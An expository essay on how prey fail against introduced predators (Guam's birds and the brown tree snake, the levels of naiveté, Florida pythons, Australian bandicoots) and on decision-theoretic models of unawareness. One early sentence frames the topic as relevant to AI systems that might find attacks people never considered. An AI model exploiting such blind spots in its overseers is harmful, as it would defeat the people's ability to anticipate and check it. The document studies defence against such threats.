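# Defending against adversaries whose strategies lie outside the defender's concepts

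## Prey that do not recognise a new predator: the problem and its terms

Prey naiveté is the failure of prey to recognise a new predator, or to respond to it effectively, because they lack experience with it. Ecologists study it mainly in places where people have introduced predators, such as foxes in Australia, stoats and rats in New Zealand, and trout in mountain lakes. In an extreme case, Guam lost almost all its native forest birds within about four decades of the arrival of a single species of snake.

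### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*), a nocturnal, tree-climbing species from Australasia, probably reached Guam as a stowaway shortly after the Second World War. *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda, 1998) links its arrival to the salvage of vehicles, aircraft and supplies left in the jungle around New Guinea since the war. The snake first became established around the harbour in the south and spread slowly, reaching all parts of the island by about 1970. One northern site had about 100 snakes per hectare in 1985. Even half that density would have been roughly ten times what biologists had recorded for other fairly large snakes away from water or dens.

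The birds disappeared as the snakes advanced, first from the south during the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s Guam's wildlife agency stopped surveying the south because no native warm-blooded animals were left to count. The northern forests still had all their native species in 1965. By 1990 most forested areas of the island held only three native vertebrate species, all small lizards. Three of the 13 native forest bird species survived in the wild on Guam in early 1998: about 50 Micronesian starlings in an urban area, fewer than 20 Marianas crows, and a few hundred island swiftlets in one cave.

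Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, argued that the snake had caused the loss of the island's forest birds. The snake's spread matched the shrinking of the birds' ranges. When Savidge set out funnel traps baited with live birds, snakes took the birds at exceptionally high rates where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never where bird populations were stable. Nobody had implicated a snake in an extinction before. Residents had also been slow to notice the snake. When Savidge polled them in the early 1980s, people at the island's northern tip said they first became aware of it in about 1982, although a visiting herpetologist had caught one there in 1968.

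Fritts and Rodda later considered pesticides, disease, hunting and habitat loss as other possible causes, and concluded that the snake was responsible for the decline or disappearance of virtually all the native forest birds. But they attributed the loss of one ground-living gecko to an introduced shrew, because the gecko had also vanished from two neighbouring islands that had the shrew but not the snake.

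The birds had no defence because Guam had no native predatory snakes, as Guiden, Bartel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predator–Prey Interactions in the Anthropocene*, and trees had been a refuge. In the northern forests of 1945, kingfishers ate skinks, very large geckos occasionally ate smaller ones, and monitor lizards took eggs and small animals when they came across them. No predator specialised in hunting through the branches at night, so sleeping on a branch had always been safe.

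Some birds held out for reasons that had little to do with recognising snakes. The last swiftlets glue their nests to a smooth cave ceiling that the snakes do not seem able to climb. Savidge found refuges for prey only in urban areas, on concrete or metal structures, and in the savanna. According to *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), species with large clutches or large bodies lasted longer, although a large body appeared only to delay a species' disappearance.

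Biologists infer the naiveté of Guam's birds from what happened to them, not from tests of their behaviour, and Fritts and Rodda could find only one test of how any Guam species defends itself. When an experimenter simulated a predator's approach, the native mourning gecko fled 37% of the time, and the house gecko, which people probably brought to the island in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time. The wider pattern of losses is consistent with this result, since almost every native species collapsed or disappeared and no introduced species is known to have died out. But an introduced species could still suffer badly. The green anole, an American lizard that sleeps on the ends of branches, made up over half of the lizards in the stomachs of snakes caught at one site in 1985, against 4% of the lizards that herpetologists collected there, and it has not turned up at that site since.

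Introduced prey also kept the snakes fed while the native species ran out, and without that food the snake could hardly have become so numerous. Fritts and Rodda therefore call the lack of shared evolutionary history "probably a major contributing factor", alongside the supply of other prey and the snake's own abilities, and that assessment seems right.

### The general problem

A defence that begins with recognising the attacker fails when the attacker matches nothing the defender knows. It can fail even if the defender is healthy, alert and well protected against everything it has met before. Decision theorists call the corresponding human condition unawareness, in which a person does not conceive of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.

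AI researchers care about this because a system that plans better than people may find options that people have not considered. Someone who guards against known attacks would then have no particular reason to guard against a new one. Ecology has the most evidence on what happens to defenders in that position.

### From Darwin's tame birds to the naive prey hypothesis

The observation is much older than the term. Charles Darwin ended the Galápagos chapter of his *Journal of Researches* (second edition, 1845) by describing how tame the birds were. He pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. On an island that settlers had occupied for about six years, he saw a boy sitting by a well with a switch, killing doves and finches for his dinner as they came to drink.

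Darwin found a more telling case in the Falkland Islands, because predators did live there. The upland geese nested on islets to stay out of reach of the foxes, yet they let people walk up and shoot them in large numbers. In Tierra del Fuego, where people had hunted for ages, birds of the same species were nearly as hard to kill as wild geese in England. Darwin concluded that a bird's fear of people is a particular instinct, separate from general caution, and that it takes generations to form. He inferred "what havoc the introduction of any new beast of prey must cause" until the instincts of the local animals had adapted.

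Ecologists now call this idea the naive prey hypothesis. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010), in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, state that prey with no evolutionary history with a non-native predator respond to it ineffectively and so suffer heavy predation. They cite work going back to Diamond and Case in 1986, but rely most on a 2006 paper by Cox and Lima. To explain why introduced predators do more damage on oceanic islands and in fresh water than on the continents, Cox and Lima proposed that island and freshwater prey are especially naive.

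Cox and Lima also introduced the idea of an archetype, a set of predators against which the same defences work. On this view, experience with one predator helps prey against others of the same archetype, so a bird that already lives with one tree-climbing snake has some protection against another. Sih and colleagues stress that some naive prey respond well to predators they have never met, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

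The term "naive" had covered several different failures, and in 2007 Banks and Dickman separated three of them as levels of naiveté. Later researchers added a fourth. The levels are easiest to understand alongside the steps of a successful defence.

### The steps of a defence

An animal under threat has to detect some sign of the predator, by sight, sound or smell, and recognise it as dangerous. It then has to choose a response, such as freezing, fleeing or hiding, and carry it out well enough to survive. The order matters because an animal that cannot tell a predator's smell from a harmless one has nothing to respond to. But prey that can make this distinction may still die in large numbers, as Carthey and Blumstein (2018) note in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*.

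Before any of these steps, predator and prey must be in the same place at the same time. Guiden and colleagues treat this overlap as the first stage of every encounter. It happens over kilometres and days, while avoiding a nearby predator happens over hectares and hours, and escaping an attack over metres and minutes. Prey can break off the encounter at any stage. Prey that live where the predator never goes don't need to recognise it, which is roughly the position of the swiftlets on their cave ceiling.

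Observers find it hard to tell the steps apart. An animal that ignores a predator's scent may not have smelled it, may have taken it for harmless, or may have understood the danger but kept feeding because it was starving. Guiden and colleagues mention hunger as one reason informed animals do not always respond.

### The four levels of naiveté

**At level 1, the prey does not recognise the threat**, so it does not start a defence. Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, showed this with hard clams from the coast of New Jersey, which burrow deeper when they sense a predator in the water. The researchers kept single clams for a week near a caged crab or with no crab. The clams dug deepest near a native blue crab. They dug no deeper near an Asian shore crab, a species first seen in the area 25 to 30 years earlier,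 than they did with no crab. In a second experiment, a shore crab spent 24 hours with seven clams, and it ate twice as many when the clams lay at the depth they chose as when the experimenters had buried them at the depth that blue crabs provoke. Failing to dig deeper therefore left the clams more vulnerable, although the experiment cannot show whether they failed to smell the new crab or smelled it and did not respond.

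**At level 2, the prey recognises the threat but responds in the wrong way.** The Asian shore crab is an example, because it is also a newcomer and adult blue crabs eat it. Papacostas and Freestone put shore crabs in a tank with food and a hidden blue crab. The shore crabs took longer to find the food and spent less time eating, so they had evidently sensed something. But they kept moving about, while European green crabs and young blue crabs stayed still for most of the trial. When the researchers tethered crabs of all three species on the open seabed for a day, predators ate every shore crab but only one green crab and one young blue crab. This was a small test, with 11 crabs in all.

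**Level 3: the prey recognises the threat and responds correctly, but the predator overcomes the response.** Clear examples are hard to find because an observer must rule out both earlier failures. The Pacific lionfish, which has invaded Caribbean reefs, comes close. Guiden and colleagues report that the defences of native fish do not work against it, and that it herds its prey and carries venom, a tactic and a weapon new to those reefs. However, it is also unusually well camouflaged, so the case probably includes some prey that never detect it and therefore mount no defence.

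**At level 4, the response is excessive and harms the prey.** The prey completes every step, but it reacts too readily or too strongly, and the lost feeding or energy offsets the lives saved. Sih and colleagues describe aquatic animals that respond to the smell of fish in general. These animals will react to an invading predatory fish, but they are also likely to avoid harmless fish. Sih and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of the results of many studies) in which avoiding predators harmed prey at least as much as the predators' kills did.

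All four levels describe behaviour, but some prey are vulnerable in ways that behaviour would not fix. The kakapo, a New Zealand parrot that evolved without mammalian predators, cannot fly, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to trace. Carthey and Blumstein put its population at 126. Recognising a stoat at once would not enable a kakapo to fly away or protect its nest from being on the ground. Conversely, Carthey and Banks (2014), in *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions*, discuss whether defences built into an animal's body might protect it even when it has not recognised a predator.

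### Why the level matters

A remedy aimed at the wrong step does little good. Prey that fail to recognise a predator need to learn to recognise it, and conservationists have tried to teach them by pairing signs of the predator with an unpleasant experience. This training does not help an animal that is already alarmed but runs the wrong way, because it needs a better response. If the prey responds correctly and is still caught, teaching it more will not help, and the remaining options are to keep predator and prey apart, reduce the number of predators, or wait for the prey to evolve better defences. An animal that overreacts needs to become more selective about what it fears, so a programme that made it warier would add to the harm.

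Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, further distinguish naive prey by the source of their inexperience. An animal raised in captivity may be naive about the predators its ancestors lived with because it has never met one, whereas a population facing a newly introduced predator has no ancestral experience of it either. They criticise conservation programmes for concentrating on removing predators and doing little to improve the responses of prey. They also describe how hard removal is. Introduced foxes and cats have long destroyed small mammals in Australia, and at one inland site a few cats caused an attempt to re-establish native mammals to fail, even though managers controlled the predators intensively.

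It remains uncertain which level applied to Guam's birds. The usual account puts them at level 1, and that may well be right. But the snake hunts in the dark, when most songbirds cannot fly safely, and it can reach almost any nest. Even a bird that recognised the snake might have had no good response, in which case teaching Guam's birds to fear snakes would not have saved many of them.

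## An attack never thought of, compared with uncertainty and with being outplayed

Human defenders, like prey, may fail to recognise an attack, or may recognise it and have no good answer. More ordinarily, they may know that an attack is possible but misjudge how likely it is. People often call all three "the unknown", but each needs a different remedy.

### Three situations

Suppose a warehouse owner is deciding how to protect her building from thieves. Under ordinary uncertainty, she has thought of the attack but does not know how likely it is. She can describe a break-in through the roof, look up crime figures, insure against it, and revise her estimate as evidence comes in.

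She is outplayed when the thief uses a kind of attack she knows but carries it out better than she can foresee. A chess amateur facing a strong engine is in this position. The amateur knows every legal move and can predict with near certainty that the engine will win, but can't predict which moves it will play.

A defender is unaware of an attack when it is on no list. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized at once that she did not know.

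In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about such decisions, Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness more broadly. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without more evidence or reflection. An owner is therefore unaware if she has merely forgotten the skylight, or if she lacks the concept of the attack. A checklist can fix forgetting, so the missing concept is the more serious problem for a defender. Among prey, lacking the concept corresponds roughly to level 1 naiveté, and being outplayed to level 3.

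### Why probability cannot express unawareness

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability someone already gives a hypothesis by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the new evidence. Evidence can therefore raise a hypothesis from 1% to 90%, but it can never raise one that starts at zero. A hypothesis that nobody has formulated has no starting probability, so the rule cannot be applied to it.

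The probabilities of the listed hypotheses must add up to one, so evidence of an unimagined attack supports an imagined one. Suppose the owner thinks thieves use either method A or method B, with equal probability. She then finds a mark on the wall that A would leave once in 1,000 cases and B once in 10,000. By Bayes' rule she should be 91% sure the thief used A. Both explanations are poor, but the calculation only compares them with each other.

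Economists tried to model unawareness by weakening what people know about their own ignorance while keeping the rest of the usual framework. In that framework, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. Dekel and colleagues set three conditions on being unaware of an event:

- The person does not know that the event is happening, and does not know that she does not know.
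- She can never know that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These conditions are hard to reject, but the framework can satisfy them only in trivial cases. If the person knows every tautology (a statement true in all states), she is unaware of nothing. If instead she correctly draws the logical consequences of what she knows, being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing.

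The proof starts from the condition that nobody can know she is unaware of a particular event. The statement "she does not know that she is unaware of it" is therefore true in every state, which makes it a tautology. The other two conditions imply that a person who is unaware of the event does not know this statement, so anyone who is unaware of something fails to know a tautology.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that unaware people do violate the assumption about tautologies, and that revising it rescues the framework. However, the result about logical consequences does not rest on that assumption, so revising it is not a full repair. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using states to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. An unaware person's descriptions should leave something out. An analyst therefore cannot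 represent an unimagined attack by giving it zero probability in the full list of attacks. The analyst needs one list of the attacks that exist and another of those the defender can conceive of.

### Games in which the players see different moves

Game theorists have built models of players who are unaware of some possible moves. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) uses a family of game trees, which are diagrams of the possible sequences of moves. One tree contains every available move, and smaller trees leave some out. At each point, a player reasons within a tree that contains only what she can then conceive of, so she cannot plan for the missing branches. After a surprise, she may reason within a larger tree.

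An unaware player also misses what she could otherwise infer from her opponent's restraint. In one of their examples, two people choose between two concerts, and one of them can make a third concert possible for the other. In one version he does so by lending his car, and if he refuses, his companion can infer something about his plans. In another he only has to mention that the concert exists, and if he doesn't, his companion learns nothing from his silence because she has never heard of the concert.

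Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe a game as each player sees it at each point, and give a small example. Player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or let B move. B then has one move that gives A 0 and B 2, and another that gives A 2 and B 3. If A knows about both moves, A lets B play and gets 2. If A has never thought of the second move, A expects to get 0 by letting B play, so A stops and takes 1, which is the right choice in the game as A understands it.

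Halpern and Rêgo also extend the idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In their version, each player's strategy only has to be the best one in the game that player believes is being played, and they prove that every game of this sort has such an equilibrium. A defender can therefore be in equilibrium, seeing no reason to change her strategy, and still be vulnerable to an attack she has not thought of.

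### What unawareness can cost

The warehouse owner has three possible defences, and thieves have three possible attacks. The table gives her loss in each case.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Guard B | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Strong vault | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She knows only about A and B. Each night she tosses a coin to decide which of them to guard against, so that thieves cannot predict her choice. Whichever of the two attacks comes, she loses 0 half the time and 10 the other half, an expected loss of 5. The vault would cost her 6, so she rejects it to save an expected 1. Tossing the coin is the best possible strategy for someone who knows only about A and B. The attacker then uses C, and she loses 100, which is 94 more than she would have lost if she had known about C and bought the vault.

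If C had been on her list, she would have needed to know very little about it to choose the vault. When C has probability q, the coin toss has an expected loss of 5 + 95q, which exceeds the vault's 6 once q is more than 1/95, or about 1%. Even with no idea of the probability, she would have chosen the vault if she wanted to limit her worst loss.

Being outplayed is easier to allow for as well. Suppose she fears that thieves may carry out A or B more skilfully than she can foresee. Suppose also that their skill adds the same amount to her losses under either guard, but nothing with the vault. If it adds more than 1, the vault is the better choice. She can allow for this without knowing what the thieves would do, just as the chess amateur can refuse to bet on winning.

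The example favors the vault, though, by assuming that it costs 6 against C, as it does against the known attacks. The owner cannot see the column for C. If C got through the vault too and cost 100, buying the vault would have gained her nothing.

### Beliefs after a discovery, and before one

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for how people's beliefs change when they discover a possibility they had missed. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. An owner who gave A and B 50% each, and who now gives C 20%, would give A and B 40% each. The process is called "reverse" because it adds possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules them out.

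The rule preserves the ratio of A to B but does not determine how much probability C should get. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. If C involves a drone, the owner may reasonably conclude that thieves are better equipped than she had thought, and raise the probability of whichever of A and B needs more equipment. This objection seems right. In any case, the rule applies only after the owner discovers C, which in the vault example she does by losing 100.

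The defender might also suspect beforehand that her list is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts a decision-maker who trusts her current model completely, however often events have overturned her earlier ones, with one who believes that her model may be missing something but cannot say what. It calls the second decision-maker introspectively unaware.

She cannot determine by logic alone whether the suspicion is correct. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves that a person whose knowledge is always true and who draws logical consequences can never know that her present knowledge has a gap. When she discovers a new event, she learns that she had a gap before, but she can only estimate from experience whether she still has one. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should be open to surprises when a situation is new or very complex, or when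 it resembles earlier ones that surprised them.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The usual way to represent such a suspicion is to reserve some probability for "something else". Philosophers call this "something else" the catch-all hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines it as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. The term comes from Abner Shimony, and *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* traces the thinking behind it to Hilary Putnam and, less explicitly, Harold Jeffreys.

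If the owner gives the catch-all hypothesis a probability above zero, the mark on the wall can in principle raise it. But to apply Bayes' rule, she also needs the probability that an unknown method would leave such a mark, and she has no good way to estimate that.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) builds the catch-all into a theory of choice. Karni and Vierø call the decision-makers in their earlier models "myopic" because those people always believe they are fully aware. The new theory adds an outcome called "none of the above". With two options and two known outcomes, there are four ways the world might turn out, and adding the extra outcome makes nine. The person gives the unknown outcome a utility, which is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her. Discoveries may reduce her sense of ignorance, as they did when explorers filled in the map of the Earth,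 or increase it, as the discovery of atoms did. Karni and Vierø leave for future work how people anticipate new options, such as a defence that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether the catch-all guides action

The vault example shows that a catch-all can change a decision only if the defender expects an unknown attack to do more harm under one option than under another. Let q be the probability that the owner reserves for an unknown attack, and let D be how much more she expects to lose to such an attack with guards than with the vault. The vault is the better choice when q × D is greater than 1 − q. If q is 5%, D has to be more than 19. If she has no reason to think the vault would do better against an unknown attack, D is zero, and her choice stays the same however large q is.

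Steele and Stefánsson show how a column headed "??" can reverse a choice. Under every contingency she can name, a policymaker may prefer to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and still decide against it because of those she cannot name. But they infer her attitude to the unknown from her choice, so it can explain her decision but cannot help her make it. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* raises the same difficulty, arguing that the possibilities people know of barely constrain how they should model the rest.

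*How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis 'all-other-hypotheses'* suggests checking whether all the hypotheses in use are predicting worse than they would if they were true. The mark on the wall would have shown this, since it was very improbable under both A and B. The test is worth running, but it depends on getting some evidence before the damage is done.

Suspicion can also be enough when one option is safer against almost anything. Halpern and Rêgo mention a country that believes its enemy may have some new military technology but cannot imagine what it is. That belief alone may encourage it to seek peace, which would help against most weapons. The owner would need some general knowledge of how her defences work, such as that a thick wall hinders anyone who has to get through it, while a guard who looks for two particular kinds of thief may do nothing about a third. This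 knowledge makes D larger than zero, and she can have it without being able to describe C.

### Cases on the boundary

Whether a known attack in a new disguise counts as a new attack depends on whether the defender has to see through the disguise to stop it. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refining a possibility, by splitting it into more detailed ones, from expanding the list of possibilities with one that is inconsistent with everything on it. A thief in a courier's uniform is a refinement of "a thief comes through the door". If the door stays locked to everyone without a key, it doesn't matter that the owner never thought of uniforms. But if her guard lets couriers in, her estimate of the loss is wrong, and the attack succeeds much as an unimagined one would.

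New combinations of known steps are harder to classify. Chess players know all the moves but cannot work out all their consequences, and Halpern and Rêgo model this as a kind of unawareness. They let a player include "virtual moves", which she believes her opponent has but which she cannot describe, and roughly estimate the result. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching and score the position they have reached. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* reinterprets unawareness as a limit on computation. Under that interpretation, an unimagined attack would be a case of being outplayed.

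That works for combinations, because an owner with unlimited time could list every sequence of known steps and eventually reach the right one. It works less well when she lacks a fact or a concept. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which gave the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever a place to breed. The doctors were familiar with beds, water, mosquitoes and fever, and more thought might have suggested a connection, but they needed evidence about how the disease spread to know that it was real.

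The remaining case is an attack that the defender imagined and then dismissed. An owner who gave C a probability of zero would choose the same guards as one who had never thought of it, and would also lose 100. The two owners may respond differently to a warning, however. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision-maker advised by an expert who shares her interests and would lose a lot by lying. The expert recommends a policy that makes sense only in a situation to which the decision-maker has given no probability. If she had considered that situation and dismissed it, she can return to it, because nothing else explains the advice, and she changes her policy. This revision is reasonable, although Bayes' rule would not allow it. If she had never conceived of the situation, she either concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and ignores the advice, or invents another explanation that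 may mislead her.

A dismissed attack is therefore an extreme case of uncertainty. The owner who dismissed C may need only a credible signal that something is wrong, but the owner who never thought of C needs someone to describe it to her.

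## How prey judge a predator they have never met

A defence can stop an attack that the defender never thought of, as the warehouse owner's vault might have done. When a new predator arrives, prey respond with instincts and habits shaped by earlier predators, and these sometimes work against the new one too. Carthey and Blumstein collect eight hypotheses about when old experience helps and arrange them in a decision tree.

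### Eight hypotheses and one raccoon

| Hypothesis | The prey's history | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Long experience with this predator, continuing today | Prey recognise it |
| Multipredator | This predator died out locally, but others remain | Prey still recognise it |
| Recoverable templates | No predators for a moderate time | Some experience quickly restores recognition |
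| Relaxed selection | No predators for many generations | Prey lose costly defences |
| Archetypes | New predator, similar to a familiar one | Prey recognise it |
| Labelling | New predator with general signs of danger | Prey sense danger but may respond badly |
| Naiveté | New predator with neither | Prey do not recognise it |
| Rapid change | New predator that arrived some time ago | Prey recognise it if they have had time to learn or evolve |

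A raccoon in Florida might meet a Burmese python, a large constricting snake from Southeast Asia that reached the state through the pet trade. The tree starts with the raccoon's history with this predator. Neither the raccoon nor its ancestors have met a python, so only experience with other predators can help. If pythons had once lived in Florida and died out, the outcome would depend on whether other predators had remained and, if none had, on how long raccoons had lived without predators.

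Raccoons have enemies, such as coyotes, but none that hunts like a python, and native snakes rarely kill even young raccoons. That rules out the archetype branch and leaves labels, the general signs of danger that raccoons respond to. If the python has none, raccoons will be naive to it, and Carthey and Blumstein rate the prospects of such a population as very poor. Once pythons have been around for some time, the last branch applies, and the outcome depends on how fast raccoons learn or evolve.

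Seven of the tree's 11 paths end with prey that can tell the predator from a harmless animal. The path also matters, because prey that recognise an archetype already have a defence that works, while prey that respond to a label may know only that something is dangerous. The tree is still a rough forecasting tool. Carthey and Blumstein concede that nobody can define how long a "medium" time without predators is for a given species, and that their grades for a population's prospects are somewhat subjective.

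### Archetypes and the Florida pythons

Ecologists can use archetypes to make predictions only if they know in advance which predators the same defences will work against. Cox and Lima proposed taxonomic families as a practical guide.

In *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, Cox and Lima (2006) argued that land animals on continents are seldom naive, because species moved between regions in the past and made the regions' predators more alike. If isolation makes prey naive, continental animals should cope with most introduced predators. This is hard to test on islands, because prey there are isolated and have also met few predator archetypes, so either could explain their naiveté.

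*Navigating new threats* (McKee, Hart and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between the two explanations by comparing raccoons with hispid cotton rats, which native snakes regularly kill. Mammal populations have collapsed in the Everglades, in southern Florida, since pythons became established there in the 1980s. The researchers worked at Paynes Prairie, a reserve more than 300 km north of the pythons' range, so that the animals could not have learned about pythons or evolved under attack from them.

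The researchers measured fear by how much food an animal leaves behind. The method is to mix a fixed amount of food into sand or another inedible material. As the animal eats, the remaining food becomes harder to find, until another mouthful is not worth the risk of staying. The amount left at that point is called the giving-up density. An animal that feels in danger stops sooner and leaves more.

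Cotton rats got millet in trays of sand, and raccoons got 100 pieces of cat food among pine pellets in a pipe with holes. The researchers arranged these feeding stations in groups of four and put a life-size replica of a python, rattlesnake or coyote, or an orange traffic cone, half a metre from each station. They used the cone to measure the reaction to any strange object. Coyotes eat both species, so the coyote replica tested whether a model could frighten them at all. The table shows the average change in the food left, compared with a night with no object.

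| Object | Cotton rats (ml of millet) | Raccoons (pieces of cat food) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | −0.6 | −21.0 |
| Coyote | +4.4 | +13.9 |
| Python | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| Rattlesnake | +4.0 | −14.4 |

Cotton rats left significantly more food near all three predators than near the cone, but raccoons did so only near the coyote. Archetypes can explain this difference, including the raccoons' indifference to the rattlesnake, because only the cotton rat has a history of snakes as predators. Isolation cannot explain it, because both species live on the same large continent and neither should have been naive.

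The raccoon result is weaker than it looks. Raccoons left about 17 more pieces of food near the python than near the cone, roughly half the difference the coyote made. With 11 groups of stations and one night of testing, the difference could easily be chance, but a test this small could also miss a mild fear of pythons. Raccoons also differ from cotton rats in many ways besides their history with snakes. Raccoon numbers have fallen in the Everglades and cotton rat numbers apparently have not, as the archetype explanation would predict, but McKee and colleagues note that body size and breeding rate probably also affect how well a population survives.

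The experiment also counts against using a predator's taxonomic family to predict whether prey will recognize it as a threat. Pythons belong to a different family from Florida's native snakes, so under that rule, cotton rats should have been naive to them. In Australia the rule seems to fail in the opposite direction. Dingoes and foxes are both in the dog family, and mainland prey had lived with dingoes for thousands of years, yet foxes still devastated these prey populations. How a predator hunts and what prey can perceive of it probably matter more than its family.

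### General signs of danger

Some features are common among predators of many kinds. Large, fast-moving fish are more likely to be predators than small, slow ones, and in some environments animals with large, forward-facing eyes are also more likely to be predators. Digesting meat produces sulphurous compounds that prey may be able to smell. Carthey and Blumstein call such features labels, and they count novelty as a label for prey that fear anything new.

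Wallabies seem to group predators together. Griffin, Evans and Blumstein (2001), in *Learning specificity in acquired predator recognition*, worked with 16 captive tammar wallabies, small relatives of the kangaroo. Half saw a stuffed fox a few seconds before a person with a net chased them around the enclosure. The others saw the fox and were chased just as often, but the two events were at least 25 minutes apart. After four rounds, the first group had become warier of the fox than the second. They had also become warier of a stuffed cat, but not of a stuffed young goat, although the goat was as unfamiliar as the fox had been.

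In a related experiment, wallabies that repeatedly saw the cat without a chase afterward still responded to it as they did to the fox. Griffin and colleagues suggest that tammars perceive predators as a natural category. Forward-facing eyes are one possible explanation, since foxes and cats have them and goats do not, but the experiment did not isolate any single feature. Cats also occasionally entered the park where the wallabies lived, so the cat may not have been entirely new to them.

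Researchers have tested the chemical label more directly. One candidate is 2-phenylethylamine, which is abundant in the urine of several carnivores and scarce in that of many plant-eaters. Rats and mice avoid it without having learned to. But the evidence comes from placental mammals, the group that includes dogs, cats and foxes. Australia's native mammalian predators, such as quolls and the Tasmanian devil, are marsupials, which separated from placentals about 160 million years ago. If a meat diet gave all predators the same warning smell, Australian prey should have recognized a fox as dangerous by its smell.

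Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, compared the odours of four placental predators (dingoes, dogs, foxes and cats) with those of three marsupial predators. They collected urine and droppings, and captured body odour by leaving a cotton towel in each animal's bedding for 14 nights. They identified the compounds in the air above each sample. The two groups differed significantly in all three kinds of odour. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation, the difference was 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for body odour. The difference was spread across many compounds, none of which accounted for more than 2.6% of it.

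An unfamiliar smell is therefore a plausible reason why Australian prey fail to recognize foxes and cats as predators. But no prey animal smelled the samples, and two very different mixtures can still share an ingredient that labels both animals as predators. Better evidence against a universal label is that no candidate compound has frightened every species tested with it. Carthey and colleagues also describe rabbits, introduced to Australia from Europe, that responded to the smell of foxes, their ancestral predators, but ignored the smell of native quolls.

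The unfamiliarity of a predator's smell may not determine how prey respond either. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, 2024) used giving-up densities to compare how small desert mammals reacted to fox scent in Australia, where foxes arrived in the nineteenth century, and in North America and Israel, where they are native. It concluded that nativeness did not determine the response, although the Australian animals should have reacted less if novelty were decisive. But their ancestors had lived with foxes for more than a century, so the result is little evidence of how prey respond in first encounters.

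### Dogs, dingoes and bandicoots

Dingoes and domestic dogs were the only predators whose odours matched in all three kinds of sample. People brought dingoes to mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago, and domestic dogs and cats came with European settlers about 200 years ago. If prey apply their experience of one predator to others that share its cues, mainland prey should be wary of dogs but still naive about cats.

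Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, tested whether bandicoots avoid Sydney back gardens where dogs or cats live. Bandicoots are small marsupials that come out of the bush at night to feed in gardens, leaving cone-shaped holes in the lawn. The researchers delivered 2,000 questionnaires and compared 52 gardens with dogs, 36 with cats and 97 without pets. Gardens with dogs were less likely than gardens without pets to have holes, and had fewer of them. Cats made no difference. Most owners rarely let their dogs out at night, so the bandicoots were probably avoiding the gardens rather than being chased away.

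Tasmania offers a comparison because dingoes never reached it. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) reports a survey of 548 Hobart residents, 37% of whom had a dog. Residents with a dog had almost the same odds of seeing a bandicoot as those without one (odds ratio 1.05, plausible range 0.68 to 1.62). Cats made no clear difference either. The danger was real, since residents reported 27 cases in which a pet had killed or injured bandicoots. Tasmanian bandicoots live with devils and quolls, but experience with these marsupial predators had apparently not prepared them for dogs.

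However, the two surveys are less comparable than they look. In Sydney, the effect of dogs appeared in the holes that bandicoots dug. In Tasmania, Frank and colleagues relied on sightings and droppings, and did not ask about holes because residents might have confused them with other animals' diggings. Sightings were the only measure that both surveys used, and they were unrelated to dogs in Sydney too. The mix of bandicoot species also differed between the cities. Experience with dingoes remains a good explanation for the Sydney result, but the contrast with Tasmania supports it less strongly than Frank and colleagues conclude.

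### Defences that outlast a predator

The multipredator hypothesis holds that natural selection should favour animals that inherit their defences as a package, because most prey have several enemies and an animal that responds to one but ignores another is likely to die. If one predator then disappears, the package is still useful against the others, so prey should keep all of it, including the defences against the missing predator. Blumstein (2006) predicts that a single remaining predator may be enough to maintain the package.

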